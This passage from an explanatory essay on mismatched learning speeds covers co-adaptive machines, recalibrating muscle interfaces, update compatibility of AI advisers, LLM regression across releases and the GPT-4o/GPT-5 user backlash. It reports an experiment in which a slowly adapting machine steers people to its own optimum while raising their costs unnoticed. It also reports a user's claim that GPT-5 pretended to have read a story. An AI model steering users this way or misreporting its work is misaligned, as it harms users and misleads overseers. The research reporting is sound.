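People's experience of the task was different, because the bar also showed them the effect of the machine's reaction. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the participant moves the cursor to −0.1. If the machine stays put, the person's cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149, and the participant will go back. If the machine copies the move, the cost falls to 0.116, and the participant will keep going. The participant only has to try a movement and see what the bar does once the machine has responded, without having a theory of the machine or even knowing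 that it exists. Chasnov and colleagues built a simulated person that works this way, testing a small movement over several of the machine's updates before taking a step. The simulation reproduced the shift from one equilibrium to the other.

The two ends of the range are weaker evidence about learning speed than they appear. At α = 0 the machine didn't learn at all, because the researchers had fixed its action at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1 it followed a fixed copying rule. These two settings show that people find the best reply to a machine that stays constant or copies. The evidence that speed itself matters comes from the gradual shift across the five settings in between. The experiment manipulated only the machine's learning speed.

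The pattern held when Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with differently shaped cost functions, and in Isa's (2024) simulations, where one side controlled 64 numbers and the other 128. None of these versions changed how quickly the consequences arrive. A participant sees the bar respond within seconds, while a doctor might wait months for a model to retrain, and by then could hardly tell which of the model's changes came from their own decisions.

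Where the machine responds quickly, an auditor can freeze its updates for a while, change nothing else, and see whether people's choices drift. If the choices drift, people had been responding to the machine's reactions as well as to its current setting, and a prediction based on the Nash equilibrium would be wrong.

To lead, a learner must adapt more slowly than the other side and take the other side's reply into account. At its slow settings, the machine still treated the person's number as given, and play stayed near the Nash equilibrium. If the slow machine had chosen m with the person's reply in mind, the outcome would have been h = −0.16 and m = −0.08, according to the formulas, and the machine's cost would have fallen from 0.020 to 0.016.

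Results from games between two people are consistent with this. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game. The pairs mostly settled at Nash equilibria, whereas individuals playing both roles, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. Two people probably adapt at similar speeds, so neither would be able to lead, but the study did not vary speed and so can't confirm this explanation.

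### Machines that learn from people's reactions

In the other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues kept the speed the same and changed what the machine learned. The machine adjusted a policy, m = Lh, that turned the person's number h into its own number m, instead of adjusting m directly. It started with L = 1, which is the copying rule. In each round, it tried two slightly different values of L in consecutive 20-second trials, compared the results, and updated L. Each experiment had ten rounds.

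One of these machines estimated how people react by adding a small constant to m in every second trial and measuring how far the person's number moved. It then switched to the rule that would be best for it if people kept reacting that way. Play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium toward the point where each side's guess about the other's reactions is correct. By the last round, the slopes of both sides' rules were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted values, but the actions lay between the two points and differed significantly from both.

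At the predicted endpoint, learning about people raises this machine's cost to 0.043, more than twice its cost under simple copying, while the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine estimated people's reactions accurately at each round, but when it picked a new rule, it didn't account for how the new rule would change those reactions.

The third machine avoided this mistake by skipping the estimate. It tried one slope in one trial and a slightly different slope in the next, measured its own cost in both, and moved L in the direction that had cost it less. Because people had already adapted to each rule by the time the machine took its measurement, the comparison included their reaction to the rule. For a given L, the person's best reply is

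h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75)

This is zero when L = 5/11, or about 0.45. The machine's cost is lowest when both numbers are zero, so people pursuing their own interests lead a machine with this rule to its best possible outcome. Over the ten rounds, play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to near that point. The person's calculated cost rises 20%, from 0.080 to 0.096, and the machine's falls from 0.020 to zero.

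The machine was the slower learner here, updating its rule about once every 40 seconds while people readjusted within each trial. It met both conditions for leading, though it had no model of the person and didn't know what the person was trying to minimize. An auditor who checked only whether people chose sensibly would have found nothing wrong, because they were choosing well given the machine's rule.

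The match to the machine's optimum is close but less certain than the significance tests suggest. People's final choices were on average 0.7 standard deviations away from it, and the final slope differed significantly from 5/11. The paper reports P values of 0.06 and 0.07 for the difference in actions, but it also reports a t statistic of 2.1, which would give a P value of about 0.05 with 20 participants. The movement toward the optimum is not in doubt. Play also moved toward the machine's optimum when Chasnov and colleagues started the machine from a different rule, and when they gave it each of nine different target points.

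The same kind of probing can also benefit the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, built a machine that searches for the outcome the person likes best, without being given or measuring the person's cost. In their simplest game, each round has two ten-second trials. In the first, the machine keeps its number constant and records where the person settles. In the second, the machine's number moves one-for-one with the person's, so the person can pull it toward a better position. The machine then uses its final number as its new estimate. If people always give their best reply, the formulas imply that the machine's error halves every round from the second round on, a half-life of 20 seconds.

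Eighty people played this version from eight different starting points, and the machine's estimates approached the person's optimum much as the simulations had predicted. The method also worked in three larger versions with 20 people each, in which one or both sides controlled two numbers. The experimenters knew the person's optimum because they had set the person's cost function, but the designer of a real assistive device usually doesn't know it. Isa and colleagues did not vary learning speed. Their machine and the one that steered people to its own optimum both updated slowly and probed people's reactions by changing a rule. People fared better with Isa and colleagues' machine because the designers had given the two machines different goals.

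## Interfaces that recalibrate while a person is using them

Chasnov and colleagues studied a machine that set one number in an abstract game. Madduri tested learning speed on a working device, a cursor that people steer by tensing their forearm muscles while its decoder recalibrates. The experimenters set the decoder's learning speed, so the study tests learning-rate mismatch more directly than most work on the subject.

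### Steering a cursor with the forearm

Fourteen volunteers, with an average age of 23 and no known motor disorders, each wore a patch of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm. They tried to keep a dot on a target that moved around a screen, using any movement they liked. Some moved the wrist like a joystick, while others opened and closed a fist or pointed a finger. The decoder calculated the dot's horizontal speed as one weighted sum of the 64 muscle signals and its vertical speed as another, so it had 128 weights in total.

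Each trial lasted five minutes and began with random numbers in the decoder. The researchers warned participants that they might have no control over the dot at first. Then, about every 20 seconds, the software updated the decoder in two steps. It first took the last 20 seconds of muscle signals and calculated the decoder that would have done best at moving the dot toward the target, with a penalty on large numbers. This refit assumes that the person was always trying to move toward the target. The software then blended the refitted decoder with the old one, a method called SmoothBatch that Orsborn and colleagues had developed for brain interfaces:

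new decoder = α × old decoder + (1 − α) × refitted decoder

The thesis calls α the learning rate, but α is the weight kept on the old decoder. The step size is 1 − α, so a larger α means slower learning, and α = 0.75 is the slow condition.

| Recalibration | α | Step size | Half-life in updates | Half-life in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 43 |
| Middle (pilot only) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 18 |
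| Fast | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 9 |

The last column uses an update interval of 18 seconds because the software updated slightly more often than the scheduled 20 seconds. The fast decoder passes the halfway point in a single update, like the hospital's model in the earlier example. After the 16 or so updates in a trial, the random starting values made up only about 1% of even the slow decoder's values.

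### Slow recalibration worked better

Every participant completed 16 trials in two blocks of eight. Each block tested every combination of two speeds, two random starting decoders and two effort penalties once, in random order. Madduri measured the distance between the dot and the target and compared the first 30 seconds of each trial with the last 30.

Tracking improved more with slow recalibration than with fast (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.0001). With 14 participants, the lowest p value this test can give is about 0.00012, and it gives that value only when all the differences point the same way. All 14 must therefore have improved more, on average, with the slow decoder. Neither the choice of starting decoder (p = 0.67) nor the effort penalty (p = 0.33) made a significant difference to tracking.

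The penalty did change how the person and the decoder shared the effort. When Madduri raised it tenfold, the decoder's numbers shrank, so the same muscle activity moved the dot less, and people's muscle responses grew to make up part of the difference. With the more responsive decoder, some people relaxed and kept the dot at about the same speed, some kept up their effort and moved it faster, and others did a bit of both.

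In the pilot, Madduri tried all three speeds in the table. Only the fastest harmed control, and the other two did not differ significantly, so the main experiment used the two extremes. If the pilot results hold, control begins to suffer somewhere between half-lives of 18 and 9 seconds. The experiment does not show that slower is always better, because it included no decoder with a half-life longer than 43 seconds and none that stayed fixed after an initial calibration.

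Madduri varied only how fast the decoder adapted. According to the thesis, the users' learning rate was unknown and could not be estimated in advance, so the experiment shows the effect of faster decoder adaptation but not the size of the mismatch between person and decoder in either condition.

### How people's own control changed

There is good evidence that people were learning too. The decoder started from random numbers in every trial, so it couldn't carry anything over from earlier ones. Both blocks contained the same eight conditions, but errors in the middle and at the end of trials were lower in the second block. The electrodes stayed in place throughout, so the improvement most likely came from the people.

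To see what people had learned, Madduri estimated each person's "encoder", the rule that turns what the person sees into muscle activity. For each stretch of about 20 seconds in which the decoder stayed constant, Madduri used linear regression to predict the 64 muscle signals from the target's position and velocity and the dot's errors in position and velocity, each measured horizontally and vertically. When Madduri ran the predicted signals through the decoder, they reproduced the dot's actual velocity with an average R² of 0.75 and its position with an average R² of 0.72. Signals shuffled in time did worse than guessing the average. The model describes people's behaviour during each stretch fairly well, though Madduri says it does not generalise well beyond the data used to fit it.

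People's encoders changed less between the start and end of a trial when the decoder was fast (p < 0.001). Ideally, the decoded response to a moving target gives the dot exactly the target's velocity. Pairs of person and decoder approached this ideal when the decoder was slow, but the fast decoder left each pair further from it.

A smaller change in the encoder could mean that people failed to keep up, or that the decoder had adjusted to them and left them less to learn. The tracking errors count against the second explanation, because people with the fast decoder still had more error to correct.

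The experiment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. In a reply, *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the regression cannot isolate what the person learned. Its estimates depend both on the person's strategy and on the situations the person encounters, which the decoder helps to create. Waggoner's proof compares a user whose strategy never changes with one whose strategy varies within each 20-second window in a way that cancels out. The regression assigns both users the same encoder. People using the fast decoder might therefore have tried a series of strategies, each too briefly to show up in the estimates.

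The estimates could also err in the other direction. When someone tracks well, the dot's errors are small, so a regression has less information about how that person responds to errors and its estimates vary more. Since people tracked better with the slow decoder, some of their larger encoder change might be statistical noise. Noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because successive estimates grew more alike during a trial in all conditions, even though tracking was improving.

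### Too fast to follow, or too noisy?

Madduri suggests two explanations for the harm, in different chapters of the thesis. One is that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for people to match. The other is that slow recalibration did better because random fluctuations in muscle activity, or changes in people's effort, affect it less.

Only the first of these is dyssynchrony, and only on the person's side. After each update, the slow decoder's data were about a minute old on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the fast one. If an outdated model of the person had caused the harm, the slow decoder should have done worse.

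The first explanation must also account for why the fast decoder kept changing. This decoder covers 94% of the distance to a fixed destination in two updates, or 36 seconds. If every refit had pointed to the same destination, people would have had more than four minutes to learn a decoder that was hardly changing. Either people's own changes kept shifting the destination, or the refits differed from one another by chance.

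Madduri's model doesn't favour the first of these. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a University of Washington news article (Gillam, 2026), describes the experiment as validating the model behind it. The model does imply that the decoder's speed matters, but it would have favoured the fast decoder. The slow and fast blends correspond to machine learning rates of 0.125 and 0.375 in the model, and in the case Madduri analysed, the pair settles fastest at 0.5. By the stability condition given earlier, the fast pair would become unstable only if people overshot by at least 25% whenever they corrected themselves. The model doesn't include noise in the muscle signals, which may be why it favours the wrong decoder.

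Each refit estimates 128 numbers from about 20 seconds of muscle signals, roughly one lap of the target's path, so a twitch or a lapse of attention during that lap will shift the result. Blending averages out some of these errors. If they are independent from one refit to the next, the standard deviation of the errors in the slow decoder is 38% of that in a single refit, compared with 58% for the middle decoder and 77% for the fast one. Under the same assumption, the typical random jump at each update is about 3.5 times larger for the fast decoder than for the slow one.

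*Model and experiments to optimize co-adaptation in a simplified myoelectric control system* provides direct evidence that the machine's adaptation speed matters. Participants produced forces with the wrist while the researchers rotated the pulling direction that the decoder assigned to each muscle. They chose this disturbance because earlier work had established how people adapt to it. They then varied the machine's gain, which is how strongly it corrected for the disturbance. In simulations, a low gain kept the final errors small, but adaptation was slow and incomplete. A higher gain sped up adaptation but increased errors by amplifying noise. The researchers confirmed this with participants, then used a variable gain to combine the advantages of both.

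Experiments on interfaces with cleaner signals provide some support for the first explanation. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) cites an experiment by Danziger and colleagues in which people struggled with a rapidly adapting interface controlled by body movements. Movement sensors generally give a steadier signal than electrodes on the skin, so muscle noise can't be why those people struggled, although people's movements also vary from one attempt to the next.

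However, many of the best-performing decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly without this harm. Madduri suggests that their users may learn at a different rate because they have more experience. Better signals or estimation methods could also explain the difference, in which case the noise explanation would also remain possible.

Noise is the simpler of the two explanations for the poor tracking. It doesn't assume a limit on how fast people learn, and it would explain why the decoder kept changing after the first minute. It may also explain why people's encoders changed less, since someone who learns to control one decoder and then gets a randomly different one has little to build on. If so, people failed to follow the decoder because its changes were random, and using more data for each refit would be a remedy, as would slowing the decoder down.

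An experiment without refits could test whether people learn less from fast recalibration because they can't follow the changes or because refitting adds noise. The researchers would first find a decoder that suits each participant. They would then move the dot's decoder smoothly from a random start to the suitable one, with a half-life of 9 seconds in some trials and 43 in others. If people still learned less in the 9-second trials, the reason would be that they couldn't follow the changes, since neither path would contain refitting noise. A second set of trials would start with the suitable decoder and add random jumps as large as those the fast blend produces. If the jumps alone reduced learning, noise would be enough to explain the effect.

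Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder during normal use, which would help distinguish a change in the person's strategy from a change in the situations the person meets. Waggoner also proposes longer sessions without a fresh start every five minutes, which would help separate brief adjustments from lasting ones, and modeling the person's strategy as a hidden state that can evolve only in limited ways. Studies of other interfaces also have difficulty isolating changes in the user. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of interfaces that turn brain activity into speech, recommends reporting learning curves and separating improvement by the user from improvement by the model. In these interfaces, a language model can also make the output more fluent without any change in the neural decoding.

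### A workable range of machine speeds

Comparing two speeds can show which is better, but finding the best speed requires testing a wider range. In *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017) did this by simulating the human and the machine as two linear learners with a shared measure of error. The learners stalled or got out of sync at some learning rates. They converged quickly across a broad range between those settings, with the machine learning at a moderate rate.

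Müller and colleagues then had people control a cursor with a mouse in a one-dimensional task while the system distorted the movement. Performance was again best when the machine recalibrated at a moderate speed, and people also rated moderate speeds highest. Because the machine's speed varied here too, this study provides evidence, which Madduri's does not, that a machine can recalibrate too slowly as well as too quickly.

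The two studies are compatible if Madduri's slow decoder is within the workable range and the fast one is above it. Comparing the learning rates can't show whether this is true, because the two machines update by different rules on different tasks. For the same reason, a designer can't apply a half-life of 43 seconds from one interface to another.

Müller and colleagues also report that the workable range was "quite independent of the human in the loop". This fits poorly with the idea that the main problem was people failing to keep up, since slow learners should then need slower machines than quick learners. Madduri and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that designers must tune the machine's rate to the user's, yet the finding suggests that one speed would suit most users, at least for simple tasks with a linear decoder. However, the mouse gives a much cleaner signal than muscle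 electrodes, so the harm from very fast machines in this task is harder to attribute to noise.

Designers of muscle interfaces are still working out whether to adjust the decoder's learning rate to the individual. In later work with Madduri's group, Annika Pfister changed the rate while people were using the decoder. Madduri considers it an open question whether the decoder should learn faster as people improve, to reach a good setting sooner, or more slowly, so that they can master the current one. *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), another University of Washington thesis, found that the decoder's adaptation settings also governed how fast people learned a harder task that combined tracking with discrete commands.

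### From moving a cursor to making a judgement

These results concern how fast a machine learns, so they don't apply to all work that people do with AI. An article by the telecommunications company Orange treats it as established that the users couldn't keep up with the fast decoder. It then quotes François Bourquin, an AI specialist at the company, on programmers who barely have time to read the code that AI writes for them. "It's the machine that waits, period," Bourquin concludes. The programmers' problem may be real, but it concerns how fast a machine produces output.

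A closer comparison is a clinician whose risk model is retrained every month, though the clinician gets much less feedback. In the cursor task, the screen refreshed 60 times a second and showed people how far off they were and in which direction. The decoder recalibrated every 18 seconds, so even if people made only one useful correction per second, they would make 18 for each version. The clinician in the earlier example learned four outcomes a month, and so would have four chances to learn about each version of the model. By this count, a model retrained monthly gives its users less opportunity to adjust than the decoder does.

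The quality of the feedback widens the gap. Madduri and colleagues cite an experiment with muscle interfaces in which people compensated for disturbances better with a decoder that gave a continuous output than with one that sorted their signals into a few categories. The continuous output showed them more about their errors. Animal studies suggest that right-or-wrong feedback alone may not be enough to learn to use a brain interface at all. In judgement tasks, people often get only this kind of feedback. They can learn from it, as the studies of trust in AI show, but the speeds measured with a cursor are a poor guide to how long they need.

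The machine had an advantage in the cursor task too. It had the target's position and could treat that as the person's goal, so it had a correct label for every moment. A risk model's labels arrive later, and some depend on what the doctor did after the alert. Slow blending can average out random errors in such labels, but it can't correct errors that are always in the same direction, like the false alarms that the simulated clinicians turned into deaths.

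The cursor also moved only if people took part, because the decoder needed their input. An AI adviser can produce an answer without human input, so the cursor experiments can't show whether people withdraw when a machine improves quickly.

The noise explanation carries over most easily, because the arithmetic does not depend on muscles or on how people learn. A bank that refits its credit model on the past month's few dozen defaults will get a model that changes at random, and loan officers will have to adjust to meaningless changes. An auditor can check for this by randomly splitting one month's data in half and refitting the model on each half. Noise alone should make these two versions differ about 1.4 times as much as two refits on separate full months. If this month's refit differs from last month's by no more than about 70% of the difference between the two half-data versions, chance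 could explain the whole update.

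## Updates that break what users have learned about an AI adviser

An update that makes a model more accurate can still leave its users worse off if the new version errs where they had learned to rely on the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may make the wrong decision about follow-up care for some of these patients.

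The doctor spent a year learning where the AI errs, and a single release made part of that knowledge out of date. This is how dyssynchrony arises in advice-taking. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a variant in which two hospitals each retrain a copy of the same system on their own patients. A doctor who works at both may then get different diagnoses for identical cases. The underlying problem, which Hatherley calls "update opacity", is that users can't tell how or why an update changed the system's behaviour. They also can't just trust the latest version, because its answers aren't always better.

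### Counting the right answers that an update breaks

For Bansal and colleagues, an update is compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the AI and the old version was right. A compatible update in the stricter sense makes no errors on any case that the old version got right, so it suits every user. Real updates rarely achieve this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close they come:

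compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

The score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, so it is 1 if the update broke none of them and 0 if it broke them all. Later research calls each broken answer a negative flip, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains.

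Two benchmarks help in interpreting the score. The first is the score if the two versions' errors were independent, which would equal the new version's accuracy. The second is the lowest possible score, which also depends on accuracy. When accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new version makes 15 errors per 100 cases. If all 15 fall among the 80 cases that the old version got right, the new version still gets 65 of those right, and the score is 65/80, or 0.81. This is the lowest possible score for this update, though it may look reassuring.

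The score counts every broken answer equally, although a broken answer does no harm if the user never relied on the AI in that kind of case. An auditor with records of which advice people accepted can calculate the score on accepted cases only, which comes closer to the definition for a particular user.

The formula also requires answers that are either right or wrong, but a model like CHARTwatch ranks patients by risk. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites work by Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023) that bases compatibility on ranks. One way to do this is to take the pairs of patients that the old model ordered correctly and count how many the new model also orders correctly.

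### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to play a game with an AI called Marvin. In each of 150 rounds, a player saw an object, such as a blue square, and Marvin's verdict on whether it was defective. The player could accept the verdict or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right verdict earned $0.04, and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. Players could learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares, but not how to judge the objects themselves, because the true labels were random.

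At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. In one group, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. In a second group, its errors narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update was compatible. In the third group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

The compatible update improved the players' results. The third group did worse than players who kept the 80% version, because it had to learn the new pattern of errors. Its performance then stabilised again.

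The pattern of errors also became more complicated, defined by three features instead of two. In the full version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that patterns with fewer features are easier to learn. The added feature can't explain why the third group did worse than the second, because both groups' patterns gained one.

The experiment varied which cases the AI got wrong after the update, but not how often updates arrived or how fast anyone learned. It therefore shows that a shift in the AI's errors can hurt a team, but not whether slower updating would have prevented the harm.

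The game's payoffs show how much the update could harm someone who knew the old version perfectly. The table shows the result if all 15 of the new version's errors fall on cases where this user had learned to trust the AI.

| User's behaviour | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old version, avoids its 20 errors | $3.20 |
| New version, same habits | $0.20 |
| New version, has learned its 15 errors | $3.40 |
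| Old version, accepts everything | $0.00 |
| New version, accepts everything | $1.00 |

With the old habits, the user still accepts 80 verdicts. Of these, 65 are right and earn $2.60, while 15 are wrong and cost $2.40. The user also still computes the 20 cases that the old version got wrong, although the new version gets them all right. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every verdict gains a dollar from the update. The update therefore does the most damage to the user who had learned the most, who now earns less than the one who accepts everything.

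After a fully compatible update, a user who kept the old habits would have earned $3.20. To earn the other 20 cents, the user would still have to learn that the AI was now right on five of the cases the user normally computes.

These figures also show how long a user takes to break even after an incompatible update. Just after the update, the user earns 3.2 cents per case less than someone who already knows the new errors. If this gap closes with a half-life of H cases, the total loss is 3.2 × H / 0.693, or about 4.6H cents. Once learned, the new version earns the user only 0.2 cents per case more than the old one, so breaking even takes about 23 half-lives. At the half-life of nearly 11 outcomes estimated from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's data, this would take about 250 cases if the user saw every outcome and about 2,500 if the user saw one in ten. With only 75 rounds left in the game, a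 player would have needed a half-life of about three rounds to break even.

This is a worst case. The half-life comes from people learning an AI's overall accuracy, not which kinds of case it fails on, and someone who suddenly realises that Marvin now fails on red circles could recover much faster. The calculation does show that the value of an update depends on its accuracy, how long people will use the new version, and how fast they learn it.

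### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by training models on 200 examples, then training new ones on 5,000. They did this for three tasks, using logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The tests involved no users and did not vary learning speed.

| Task | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Compatibility score |
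|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every model ranked cases better after its update, but each also got wrong at least 24% of the cases its old version had got right. For the logistic regression that predicted deaths in hospital, the figure was 60%, although the neural network for the same task had the highest score in the table.

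With a score of 0.40, if the old model had been right about 80% of patients, the new one would be wrong about at least 60% of those, or 48% of all patients. The new model could match the old one's accuracy only if the old one had been right about no more than roughly 62% of patients. So either the original model was poor or the updated one gave more wrong yes-or-no answers even though it ranked patients better. The AUC can't show which, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients and doesn't depend on the cut-off above which the model predicts death. If many of the new errors arose because risk estimates shifted relative to the cut-off, resetting the cut-off could restore many of the old answers without retraining.

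The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is also much larger than the increase in a typical monthly retraining. A model trained on 200 examples gets some answers right by chance, and a better model will get some of those wrong. The table therefore shows that better ranking doesn't guarantee compatibility, but it doesn't estimate how much a routine update breaks.

Bansal and colleagues propose making new errors more expensive during training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, which for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true answer. They add a second term:

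total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases that the old version got right

The number λ sets how much compatibility counts. In effect, cases that the old version got right weigh 1 + λ times as much as the others. If the new model gives the true answer a probability of 0.4, the ordinary loss is 0.92. With λ = 2, the loss is 2.75 if the old version got the case right and still 0.92 if it got the case wrong.

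With a small λ, the logistic regressions became more compatible and lost little performance. Raising the compatibility score further reduced performance more. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalties that pushed the new model's probabilities toward the old model's, either on all cases or only on those the old model had gotten right. These penalties worked less well on all three tasks because the old model's probabilities were unreliable.

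Compatibility has drawbacks too. The penalty gives extra weight to cases the old model got right, so if it was right less often about one group of patients, retraining will give that group less weight than the others. The old model's answers must also be judged by the current standard. After the definition of sepsis changed in 2016, a designer who protected answers that were right under the old definition would have preserved that definition's mistakes.

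The alternative is to teach users about the new version. Hatherley considers explanations that contrast how the two versions behave and documentation that changes with the model, and finds limitations or risks in both, as in compatible updating. Bansal and colleagues note that developers may release updates too often to retrain users each time, and that people may be unable to understand a summary of what changed. They see teaching users and compatible updating as complementary.

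### Language models lose right answers too

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases in four families of open language models (Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma). In one example, the older Qwen model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one named the howler monkey. The table gives the range of compatibility scores across five updates.

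| Test | Kind of task | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions | 0.71–0.75 |
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice questions | 0.53–0.71 |
| GSM8K | Word problems in arithmetic | 0.76–0.97 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 0.45–0.95 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 0.75–0.90 |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 0.86–0.90 |

The lowest score came from an update of Mistral that raised accuracy on MATH by 1.8 percentage points. The new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old version had solved. Anyone who compared only average accuracy would have concluded that little had changed.

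Many of the lost answers were probably ones that no user would have relied on. On GPQA, the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and an update can easily change a lucky guess. On MMLU-Pro, where the models had to answer without reasoning first, the old versions were right only 28% to 42% of the time. GSM8K is a better guide to what happens with a reliable adviser. In the three updates where the old version solved more than 1,000 of the 1,319 problems, the new version got between 3% and 8% of those solved problems wrong.

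These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between December 2023 and April 2025, and the rates may not hold for today's much stronger models. Each model answered each question only once, with randomness switched off. In a chat product, the same version may give different answers to the same question, so an auditor should first ask the old version every question twice to measure this normal variation. Only losses beyond it count as effects of the update. Sheng and Lu's study had no human participants and did not vary learning speed.

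The old version's confidence partly predicted which multiple-choice answers an update would break, but it was a poor guide for code. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old version had been less confident about a randomly chosen answer that the update broke than about a randomly chosen answer that it kept. If confidence carried no information, this would happen 50% of the time. Across updates, it happened 74% to 84% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 44% to 64% of the time on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. A programmer who had learned to rely on the old version's confident answers would therefore have had little protection from the update's errors.

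The lost answers are also hard to catch as they occur. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence identified them fairly well (82% to 85% on the same measure), but only among questions that the old version was known to have answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

Sheng and Lu then tested a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. In one case it recovered 40% of the correct answers lost in the update, but the old version also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have got right. The fallback produced a clear net gain for only one of the three updates they tried, adding 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval by recovering 5 of 17 lost programs.

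Developers can instead try to prevent the losses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes methods that cap the share of lost answers during training, combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case. Its own method is for a model that is learning when to decline to answer. The model may replace an answer only with a refusal, and the developers set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many right answers would be lost. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a method by Schumann and colleagues that mixes the weights of the old and new models, much as the slow muscle decoder mixed each refit with the previous decoder.

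Some of these methods make the new model imitate the old one. This approach worked poorly for Bansal and colleagues, but their old models were trained on only 200 examples, and a good old model is more worth imitating.

None of these training methods helps if the change comes from outside the model. Many products search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model. *RAGFlip* examines what happens when a developer replaces the search component with one trained independently. Queries that worked before can then fail even though the language model hasn't changed. An auditor should record changes to the search component alongside changes to weights and prompts.

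### When users complain about a new model

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. The protest, known as Keep4o, is the best-known reaction to a version change, but it does not by itself show that GPT-5 gave worse answers.

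Some people did report worse answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who said that GPT-4o had given sharp criticism of fiction, but that GPT-5 made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read the story. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one commenter found the new model better at some tasks and worse than its competitors at others. Another compared the old model's removal to losing a companion.

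Other users objected to the change regardless of how good the new answers were. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one user: "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Paying customers in the same study complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, so they had practical reasons to resist a replacement even if it was better on average.

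*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also notes that no published study had measured the claims behind the protest, and sets out to measure them. Without such measurements, it is too early to treat the complaints as grief alone. The posts came from people who felt strongly enough to write, so we can't tell from them how common each reason was. These studies of user reactions also did not vary learning speed.

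An organisation that is about to change models can use a blind test to tell the explanations apart. It collects prompts that experienced users wrote for the old version, and prompts for the same tasks from people who have used neither version. Graders then compare the two versions' answers without knowing which version gave each answer.

| Explanation | Experienced users' prompts | Newcomers' prompts |
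|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | New version does worse | New version does worse |
| Outdated habits | New version does worse | No difference |
| Dislike of the change | No difference | No difference |

Only outdated habits are a form of dyssynchrony, and they should fade as people learn the new version. The test covers habits of asking the AI for advice. To detect outdated habits of trusting that advice, the organisation can check whether experienced users accept more wrong answers from the new version than newcomers do. Players with old habits would do the same in Bansal and colleagues' game.

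The test has to happen while the old version is still available. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI offers no fixed copy of GPT-4o later than the one from November 2024. Researchers therefore can't calculate a compatibility score for the last version people used unless someone saved its answers. A file of a few hundred typical cases, with the old version's answers and the correct ones, would be enough to check each new release.

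An update can do harm even if no users complain. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures. But repaired trust is useful only if the new version deserves it, so telling users about an update can't replace measuring what it broke.

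### Did the Boeing 737 MAX learn?

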